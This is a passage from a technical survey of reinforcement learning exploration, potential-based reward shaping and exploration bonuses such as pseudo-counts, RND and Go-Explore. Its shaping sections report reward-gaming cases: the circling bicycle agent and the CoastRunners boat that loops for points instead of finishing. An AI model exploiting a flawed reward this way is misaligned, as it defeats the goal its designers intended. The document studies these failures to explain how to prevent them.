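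Both changes make the agent's estimates record where it has been, so it explores even though it always takes the action with the highest estimate. With a step cost and estimates that start at zero, the first attempt at an action lowers its estimate to $-1 + 0 = -1$. Untried actions stay at 0, so the agent prefers them on its next visit. If it keeps moving around a region without finding the goal, the estimates there keep falling until an action leading out of the region has the highest estimate. Optimistic starting values have the same effect. With a goal reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and all estimates starting at 1, the estimate for an action that does not reach the goal drops to $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

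The number of steps to the goal then grows at worst with the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, proved that no method that starts without knowledge of the task has a better worst case in general. They described a space of $n$ states in which any such method can need $(n^3 - n)/6$ steps, or 1,540 for 21 states. According to Koenig, a random walk there takes more than $(n-1)!$ steps on average, or over two quintillion for 21 states. An agent that also learns a map and plans with it has the same worst case over all spaces, but in some spaces it needs only about $n^2$ steps while Q-learning can need $n^3$.

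In the lock, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. If an agent knows how many correct presses it has made and starts with all estimates at 1, it opens the lock within 21 attempts. A wrong press ends the attempt and drops the estimate for that button to 0 (with a learning rate of 1), while the estimate for the right button stays above 0. The agent therefore makes each of the 20 possible mistakes at most once.

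A penalty for each step works badly in the lock. If every press gives a reward of −1 and opening the lock adds nothing, a wrong first press gives a total of −1, while the full combination gives −20. The agent is likely to learn to fail immediately. Koenig and Simmons's tasks avoid this problem because an episode ends only at the goal, and the agent can always reach it.

Their proofs also assume that each action always has the same result. Koenig notes that when results vary by chance, a few unlucky ones can make a good action look worse than it is, and an agent that always follows its highest estimate may never try it again. A search that is cubic in the number of states is also no use when there are too many states. Suppose the lock accepted any 20 presses before testing the combination, and didn't show how many were right. Every sequence of presses would be a separate state, making more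 than two million states, and the agent would have to try the combinations one by one. Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for novelty, later extended the idea to tasks with too many states to list.

### Shaping, and agents that went in circles

Whitehead's remedy was to add an outside critic that watches the agent and sometimes responds to an action with a positive number if it was the best one and a negative number if it was not. With the critic, the bound on search time was linear in the number of states, even when the critic responded only occasionally. The critic responded only after the agent had moved to another state, where the advice no longer applied. If the agent could undo a bad move, the bound depended only on the length of the solution, not on the size of the state space. Whitehead stored the critic's feedback separately from the value estimates and let old feedback fade,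 so that its influence could end once the critic stopped giving it.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner had called a similar technique *shaping*. In 1943 he and his colleagues wanted a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a toy bowling alley with its beak. They waited to reward the first swipe, but none came. They then rewarded anything that slightly resembled a swipe, such as looking at the ball, and gradually required closer approximations. Within minutes the bird was hitting the ball hard. In the 1990s robotics researchers borrowed the idea. Maja Matarić, for example, trained robots to gather pucks by rewarding them for subgoals, such as picking up a puck, and for getting closer to home while carrying one.

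Once the pigeon could do better, Skinner stopped rewarding it for glancing at the ball. In reinforcement learning, however, many shaping rewards remain throughout training, so an agent can keep collecting them.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Suppose each metre of progress earns a reward of 1, without discounting. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres takes the agent 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres back, so it earns 40. After 26 laps, the agent has earned 1,040, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding straight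 to a goal a kilometre away.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a later case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players. The designers wanted it to win the race and had relied on the game's own score as a substitute for that goal.

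### A progress reward that cannot pay for loops

The cyclist would have gained nothing by circling if riding away had cost as much as riding towards the goal paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives, on top of the extrinsic reward,

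$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof adds up these payments from step $t$ to the last step $T$, discounting them like any other reward:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{\,T-t+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the final state has potential 0, only $-\Phi(s_t)$ remains. (In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to nothing as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) The shaped return is therefore the original return minus the potential of the state where the agent began counting. Averaging over episodes gives, for every policy $\pi$,

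$$Q'^{\,\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q'$ is the value in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, whichever policy the agent follows later. The best action stays best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, points out that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, which matters because agents rarely learn perfect ones.

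A corridor with four squares, A, B, C and D, illustrates the shaping rewards. Reaching the goal beyond D gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 0.2 at A, 0.4 at B, 0.6 at C, 0.8 at D and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Extrinsic reward | Shaping reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
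| C to D | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
| D to goal | 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.20 |

The discounted shaped return from A is $0.16 + 0.126 + 0.097 + 0.146 = 0.529$. The original return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, which is higher by 0.2, the potential of A. An agent that first goes from A to B and back receives a reward of $-0.22$ for the step back. Its shaped return is 0.390, again exactly 0.2 below its original return of 0.590.

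Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 0.5 for every step to the right and no penalty for a step to the left. Walking straight to the goal then yields a return of about 2.45, but stepping back and forth between A and B forever yields 2.63, so an agent that learns this task perfectly never reaches the goal.

The rule that every final state must have potential 0 is easy to break by accident. A chess program's potential might be 0.05 times its lead in pieces. If the program loses while three pieces ahead and the final step does not subtract the 0.15, it keeps a reward for material in a lost game. Under the rule, the final step subtracts whatever potential the program has, whether it wins or loses.

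Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form makes the agent learn a worse policy in some task. The reason is easiest to see without discounting, where a shaping reward is a difference of potentials exactly when every route between two states gives the same total. If one route gives 2 more in shaping reward than another, a designer can build a task in which the other route is better by 1 in the task's own reward, and an agent trained with the shaping reward will choose the worse route.

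The converse applies to rewards that must be safe in every task. In a particular task, other reward changes may also be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### The ideal potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one, but some make learning much easier. The best choice is the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return under the best possible policy. The total reward for a step is then

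$$r + \gamma\,V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which is the temporal-difference error with perfect estimates. On average it is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent that compares only the average reward of its next step therefore acts optimally. In the corridor, $V^*$ is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from A to D. Every step forward has a total reward of 0, while a step back from B to A has $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.81 = -0.154$. The delay has gone, each action receives its own credit, and the agent no longer needs to reach the goal to find out which way to go.

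A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train an agent, but may have a rough estimate of it. Ng and colleagues tested one on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move gave a reward of $-1$ and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that heads for the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. On a 10-by-10 grid, the start has a potential of $-18/0.8 = -22.5$. Shaping sped up learning, even when they halved the potential.

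In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues estimated that the task could be done in $t$ moves and assumed that its five stages took equally long. After $n$ flags the potential was $-t\,(4.5 - n)/5$, so each new flag raised it by a fifth of $t$. This rewards subgoals, as Newell had wanted, but it cannot make the agent pursue them instead of the goal.

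Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much shaping can shorten learning. Their measure was the reward horizon, which is how far ahead an agent has to look before the rewards separate good actions from bad ones. When the horizon is short, the agent can confine its search to a "critical region" of states. They proved that the learning time of a simple algorithm depends on the size of this region, however large the rest of the task is.

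### A safe reward can still be unhelpful

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but starts with each estimate higher by the potential of its state. The shaped learner's error after a step is

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$$=\; r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

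The second line is the error of the learner that started with higher estimates. If the two learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on differences between the estimates within each state, as in nearly all common methods. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose program keeps its estimates in a table should start them at the potential and leave the rewards unchanged.

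His result also explains why step penalties and optimistic starting values work alike. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal, shaping can use a potential of 0 for the goal and $1/\gamma$ for every other state. An ordinary step then gives a reward of $\gamma \cdot 1/\gamma - 1/\gamma = 1 - 1/\gamma$, and the last step gives the same reward, $1 + 0 - 1/\gamma$. With a discount of 0.9, every step has a penalty of 0.11, including the last. A Q-learner with this penalty and starting estimates of zero behaves exactly like one with the original goal reward and starting estimates of 1.11.

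The equivalence also means that a bad potential can make exploration worse. Wiewiora warned that initial estimates below the true values can lead to the exponential search Whitehead described. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent walks into a dead end three squares from the goal, with a wall in between. If it bumps into the wall, it stays where it is and the shaping reward is $0.9 \times (-3) + 3 = 0.3$. If it steps back to distance 4, the shaping reward is $0.9 \times (-4) + 3 = -0.6$. An agent that always follows its highest estimate can keep bumping into the wall forever. The theorem guarantees that reaching the goal would still bring a higher return, but the agent hasn't learned this because it has never reached the goal.

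Adding 10 to the potential everywhere except at the goal fixes this case, because a bump then gives a reward of −0.7 and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko (2025) derived how to choose such a constant from the starting estimates and the task's own rewards, so that the designer can keep the preferences built into a potential and still get useful exploration. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Jacob Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) avoided designing a potential by using the agent's current value estimate, and reported faster training on Atari games. Before the first reward arrives, however, this estimate has no information about where the goal is.

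Shaping is even more limited with policy gradients. If the method waits for the full return, shaping only replaces $G_t$ with $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, which is the same as subtracting a state-dependent baseline. This can reduce noise, particularly if the potential is close to the true value, but it gives the agent no new reason to explore.

Suppose the potential in the lock is 0.05 for each correct press so far, which makes it 0.15 after three. A wrong press then loses the 0.15. A right press earns another 0.05, but the agent loses 0.20 if it fails later in the attempt. The return from this point is −0.15 in both cases, so a failed attempt does not show which button was right. Many policy-gradient programs use a learned value estimate in place of the later rewards instead of waiting for the end of the attempt. If that estimate starts at zero, the program initially gets +0.05 for the right button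 and −0.15 for the wrong one, so shaping does guide it. This help comes from the program's own estimates, as it does in Q-learning.

### Potentials in practice

Most successful work on robots has used direct rewards, which are given for being in a good state and have no such guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) compared direct and potential-based rewards on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run. The basic reward was for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for things like high torque and falling. Jeon, Heim and colleagues added three terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs, either as direct rewards or as potentials. They trained each version ten times.

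Potentials hardly sped up learning. All versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, though the variance between runs was about half as large with potentials as with direct rewards (0.95 against 1.9). The clearer benefit was that the weights needed less tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the results changed far less with potentials. A large direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because running involves leaning and swaying. The robots ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct rewards, almost exactly the height the designers had chosen, and 0.639 metres with potentials.

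This study says little about sparse rewards, since the basic reward already came at every step. Nor did it use the exact formula from the theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that training could become unstable with the discount in the shaping term, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the returns. The shaping reward they used splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

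The part in brackets is safe. The rest is a direct reward at one hundredth of its usual weight. That may be small enough to do little harm, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Human advice often does not come as a potential, because a teacher may find it easier to say "go right or down" than to rate every state. In 2003 Wiewiora and two colleagues extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, but the agent then has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, or its policy may change. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning such a potential during training, so that the shaping reward approaches the teacher's advice. They believed the policy would be safe if the potential started at zero.

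In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in that argument. The potential changes as the agent learns, so starting it at zero does not protect the policy, and bad advice can lead the agent to a worse one. Their correction restored the guarantee, but in their experiments good advice then no longer sped up learning. They replaced it with a method that leaves the rewards unchanged and instead biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early in training. The bias is gradually reduced to zero, much as Skinner stopped rewarding the pigeon for looking at the ball. In their tests, good advice sped up learning, and misleading advice did not stop the agent from reaching the optimal policy.

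## Paying agents to explore, 2002 to 2021

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely met, whether or not they bring it closer to success. Designing one takes less knowledge than designing a shaping reward, which requires some idea of where success lies. Researchers proved that in tasks with few states, such bonuses avoid the exponential search times of random exploration. Later work tried to achieve the same effect in video games, where screens rarely repeat exactly, and concentrated on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Between 2015 and 2020, the best scores in that game rose from zero to above the human world record. However, the record-breaking agent had help that the others lacked, and the bonuses did little in most other games.

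### Counting visits

The bonuses are based on *optimism under uncertainty*, the principle that an agent should value a little-known action as highly as the evidence allows. The agent then either gains by trying the action or learns that it is bad and stops taking it.

R-max, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies the principle literally. The agent records where each action has led and what reward it brought. Until it has tried an action $m$ times in a given state, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward at every later step. It then follows the best plan according to these records and assumptions. If the plan avoids all little-tried actions, the agent has good data on every action in it, and since the agent can only have overestimated the little-tried actions, no other plan can be much better. If the plan leads to a little-tried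 action, the agent uses up one of that action's trials. There are only $m$ such trials for each action in each state, or 200,000 in total with 1,000 states, four actions and $m = 50$, so the number of poor steps grows polynomially with the size of the task.

MBIE-EB, which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008, replaces the fixed threshold with a bonus that shrinks gradually. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give its value function as

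$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\big[V(s')\big] + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}\right]$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average reward so far, $\hat{P}$ is the observed frequency of each next state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

The bonus uses a square root because the typical error of an average over $N$ results shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If an action wins half the time, the typical error is 0.25 after 4 trials and 0.05 after 100. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 0.5 and then 0.1, twice the error each time. A bonus of $1/N$ would fall to 0.01 after 100 trials, a fifth of the error, and the agent could abandon a good action after a run of bad luck. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

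MBIE-EB also addresses the problem Koenig noted with optimistic starting values, which a few unlucky results can permanently erase. An unlucky action keeps its large bonus while the bonuses of the other actions shrink with use, so the agent eventually tries it again.

### Montezuma's Revenge and pseudo-counts

In Montezuma's Revenge the player explores an underground temple full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb down ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network, played many Atari games well in 2015. But it never scored above zero in Montezuma's Revenge during training, according to *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*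 (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023).

DQN explored with *ε-greedy*, a rule that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one. A count-based bonus could not simply replace this rule, because nearly every screen is new in some detail and would have a count of zero.

Bellemare and colleagues solved this with a *pseudo-count*, which also goes up when the agent sees similar screens. They trained a model to assign each screen $s$ a probability $\rho(s)$, based on the screens so far. Let $\rho'(s)$ be the probability that the model would assign after seeing $s$ once more. If the model were keeping real counts, $\hat{N}$ sightings of $s$ out of $\hat{n}$ in total, the two probabilities would be

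$$\rho(s) = \frac{\hat{N}(s)}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho'(s) = \frac{\hat{N}(s)+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

Solving for the count gives

$$\hat{N}(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,\big(1-\rho'(s)\big)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}$$

If one more sighting of a screen raises the probability the model assigns it from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 2.01%, the model has little left to learn about such screens, and the pseudo-count is 196. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.035 at a count of 2 and 0.004 at 196.

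The model was crude, shrinking each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey and predicting each pixel from its neighbours. But a DQN agent with the bonus visited 15 rooms within 50 million frames of play, compared with two for an agent without it. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) continued this work with neural networks as the probability model.

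The result also depended on the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues gave the same kind of bonus to an actor-critic program, which learns a policy and a value function separately, and the program averaged at most 1,127 after 200 million frames.

### Curiosity and random networks

Another way to detect novelty is to train a network to predict something and reward the agent where the prediction is poor. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which predicts the consequences of the agent's own actions. Predicting every pixel of the next screen would reward the agent for watching leaves move in the wind. ICM therefore first learns a compact description $\phi(s)$ of each screen, by training a network to work out from two successive descriptions which action the agent took. This encourages the description to keep only what the agent can affect.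 A second network then predicts the next description from the current one and the action, and its error is the bonus:

$$b_t = \big\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM on Doom and Super Mario Bros. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) later tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, where ICM averaged 1,161 points after 50 million frames. The same learner with ε-greedy exploration averaged 553.

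Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, chose a stranger prediction task. They took a neural network $f$ with random weights and never trained it. A second network $\hat{f}$ learned to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent visited, and its error was the bonus:

$$b_t = \big\|\hat{f}(s_t) - f(s_t)\big\|^2$$

The second network can match the random outputs only on screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new kind of screen. In a test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained this network mostly on zeros and added varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit.

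Random network distillation (RND) averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a human average of 4,753. The same learner without an exploration bonus averaged 2,497. Training took 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at normal speed. In a separate experiment, agents that received only the bonus still found more than half the rooms, because some objects that score points, such as keys, also open the way to new rooms.

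RND succeeded partly because of how it combined the exploration bonus with the extrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues estimated the future bonus and the future extrinsic reward separately, then added the two estimates. They let the bonus return continue past "game over", since a player who dies while trying to reach a secret room can still reach it in the next game. They ended the extrinsic return at "game over", because otherwise the agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this for ever.

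### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argued that bonuses leave two problems unsolved. The first is *detachment*. For example, an agent that starts between two long corridors might explore 30 rooms of the left one, then switch to the right one for a while. By the time it finishes there, it may have forgotten how to get through the left corridor, and it has already used up the bonuses in those 30 rooms, so nothing leads it to room 31. The second is *derailment*. If reaching a distant room takes a long, exact series of moves, the agent's random exploratory actions will usually disrupt the series on the way.

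Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, together with the best sequence of actions found for each. It repeats three steps:

1. It chooses a place from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. It returns there without exploring, in the basic version by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. It takes 100 random actions from there and adds any new places to the archive.

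Go-Explore avoids storing millions of nearly identical screens by treating screens that look the same when shrunk to a very low resolution as one place. It chooses a place to explore from with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where $C$ counts earlier visits. This weight is nearly the same as the old count-based bonus, but it determines where exploration starts instead of adding to the reward.

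The first phase produces a recorded sequence of actions, which fails as soon as anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on the recordings, in a version of the game with *sticky actions*. In this version, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose.

The table compares mean scores on Montezuma's Revenge. The frames for Go-Explore cover both phases.

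| Method | Mean score | Training frames | Extra help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 0 | 50 million | None |
| ICM, as tested by Taïga and colleagues | 1,161 | 50 million | None |
| Pseudo-counts with DQN | 3,439 | 100 million | None |
| RND | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | None |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 12 billion | Saved game states |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 11 billion | Saved game states; position, room, level and keys |

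The last score is above the human record of 1.2 million. The domain knowledge changed only what counted as a new place and which places the program was more likely to start from. An earlier version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), averaged 666,474 with such knowledge and 43,763 without it.

Saved states can be restored only in a simulator, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to return to archived places. This version averaged 97,728 points using the domain knowledge but no saved states. Resets therefore cannot explain all of the gain over earlier methods.

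A more direct comparison with bonuses used a simulated robot arm that received a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves within 20 million frames. A learner with a count-based bonus, using the same definition of a place, found no reward in two billion frames. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment.

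### Noise, fading bonuses and a moving target

An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can keep watching a television showing static, because it can never predict the next image. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this "noisy TV" problem in Montezuma's Revenge when they replaced RND's prediction task with one like ICM's, predicting features of the next screen. The average score fell to 400, and the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. With sticky actions, it could not predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway, so the prediction error never went away.

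RND avoids this trap because its target depends only on the current screen, but noise can still produce screens that look new. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to counting visits. On every visit to a state, the program flips a coin to label it +1 or −1 and trains a network to predict the label. After $N$ visits, the best possible prediction is the average of the $N$ labels, and the square of that average is expected to be $1/N$. The program can therefore estimate the count from the size of the prediction. On the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, this bonus did no better than RND, but it did better when the game repeated actions more often.

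Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which the agent's prediction error falls after it trains on new data. Static on a television never becomes more predictable, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Researchers had this idea in the 1990s, but Burda and colleagues considered such methods to require too much computation to run at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a newer version that made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

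**Bonuses can also fade too early.** A bonus shrinks as the agent visits a place, even if the agent has not yet learned anything useful there. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of RND, because the second network eventually imitates the first so well that the bonus disappears. Fading bonuses are a particular problem when the agent must retrace its steps, for example to carry a key back through familiar rooms. One solution is an *episodic* bonus, which resets at the start of each episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) found that RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge and an episodic bonus did badly, while the reverse was true in simulated buildings with varying layouts. Multiplying the two bonuses gave decent results in both settings, but did not beat either bonus on its best task.

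A shrinking bonus also makes the value function harder to learn, because the values it must estimate keep changing. If the bonus for a room is $1/\sqrt{N}$ on the Nth visit, an estimate that was right on the first visit is ten times too high by the hundredth. Temporal-difference learning carries values back only gradually, so the bonus may be nearly gone by the time its value reaches the start of the game. Bellemare and colleagues noted that their DQN learned much more slowly than the model that supplied its bonuses, and they partly compensated by mixing full returns into its updates. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running measure of how much its returns varied, and their separate value estimates kept the changing bonus from disturbing the estimate for the extrinsic reward. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies RND by drawing the target from a random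 distribution, to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse.

### Do bonuses help in other games?

Each new bonus had been tested with a different learner and training time, so nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the bonus. Taïga and colleagues therefore added several of them to one learner, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames. They first tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was customary. The bonuses clearly helped in that game, where RND and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points, but the newest bonus did no better than the oldest.

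On six other games with sparse rewards, the advantage over ε-greedy exploration disappeared. Across 60 Atari games, bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. These are average scores after 50 million frames:

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
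| Pitfall! | −4 | −4 | −14 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 |

Taïga and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. Tuning the bonuses on five easier games did not change the overall findings. When training was extended to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge benefited.

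The lack of a difference on the hard games has at least two causes. In Venture, ε-greedy exploration already beat the human average of about 1,190, so a bonus had little left to add. The game was considered hard because weaker learners had done badly on it. In Pitfall!, no method scored at all, so the game was too hard for every bonus tested. Go-Explore later averaged 6,954 on Pitfall! without domain knowledge, which suggests that the game required better exploration.

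The comparison was also somewhat unfair to RND. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), that they had tested only RND's bonus, without the other techniques critical to its original score. Still, the importance of those techniques supports their main point that much of the reported progress came from things other than the bonus.

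### How a bonus changes the best policy

Pseudo-count bonuses ruined performance on Robotank, which is not a hard game to explore, because the agent maximises the sum of the extrinsic reward and the bonus. Suppose an agent knows a 100-step route to a goal with a reward of 1, but could spend those steps in an unexplored region where each screen gives a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{N}$ on its $N$th visit. Without discounting, exploring the region is worth more until the bonus falls below 0.01 per step, which takes 25 visits to each screen. If the region has a million screens, the agent will explore for about 25 million steps before it goes to the goal. If the bonus rewards prediction error instead, and the region produces errors endlessly, the agent may never leave.

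Burda and colleagues saw a milder form of this behaviour. Once their agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it would often jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. They suspected that these moments still looked new to the agent because it had rarely survived them before.

The potential-based theorem does not protect against this, because an exploration bonus is usually not a difference of potentials. An agent that walks into a new room and back receives a bonus in both directions. A designer could restore the guarantee by subtracting all the agent's bonuses at the end of each episode. Without discounting, the bonuses would then add up to zero for every policy. But they would no longer encourage exploration in a learner that waits for full returns, as with the shaped lock earlier. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*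 (2021) nevertheless calls potential-based exploration promising, because one such method, PotER, did well on Montezuma's Revenge with much less training than other methods.

A different repair learns a correction to the bonus. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, proposed in 2022 to train the agent on the sum of three rewards:

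$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) + R_\phi(s,a) + B(s)$$

$R$ is the extrinsic reward and $B$ is a count-based bonus. During training, the program adjusts $R_\phi$ to increase only the extrinsic return, raising it for actions that have led to more extrinsic reward than usual and lowering it for the rest. $R_\phi$ can therefore come to outweigh a bonus that draws the agent away from extrinsic reward. Until the agent finds its first reward, there is no extrinsic reward to train $R_\phi$ on, so the bonus has to guide exploration.

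*The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma Revisited* (2024) introduces AdaZero, which adjusts, state by state, how much the agent explores and how much it relies on what it has learned. Adding it to RND raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 1,810 to 6,390. Adding it to PPO, a common policy-gradient method, raised the score from 440 to 6,630. Plain PPO had averaged 2,497 in Burda and colleagues' experiments, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. AdaZero's improvement is also weak evidence about other games, given what Taïga and colleagues found.

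### After the agent finds the reward

Even in Montezuma's Revenge, finding a reward was only part of the difficulty. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. DQN trained for many millions of steps, so it probably picked up the key many times, but it did not learn to fetch it.

An exploration bonus doesn't show which of the agent's actions led to the key. When Bellemare and colleagues removed the full returns from their agent's updates, it still visited far more rooms than an agent without a bonus, but its value estimates became unreliable and its performance soon collapsed. RND improved greatly when Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor for extrinsic rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, which increases the discounted value of a reward 300 steps away from 5% to 74% of its full value.

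The end of the first level shows the limits of both remedies. The level has four keys and six doors, every door uses up a key, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors closed and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. RND's bonus was too small to make up for that lost reward, and the agent saved its keys only rarely, by accident. To learn from those accidents, it would have had to connect its success to having left doors closed much earlier.

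Taïga and colleagues suggested in 2019 that better credit assignment, rather than better bonuses, might explain recent progress on several of the hard games. They later urged researchers on exploration and on credit assignment to work together. Go-Explore's use of training frames also suggests that credit assignment matters. Without domain knowledge, it used two billion frames to find good sequences of actions and ten billion more to turn them into a reliable policy. Its recordings prove that a sequence works, but not which of its actions were necessary.

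## Full-length games with and without shaped rewards, 2016 to 2019

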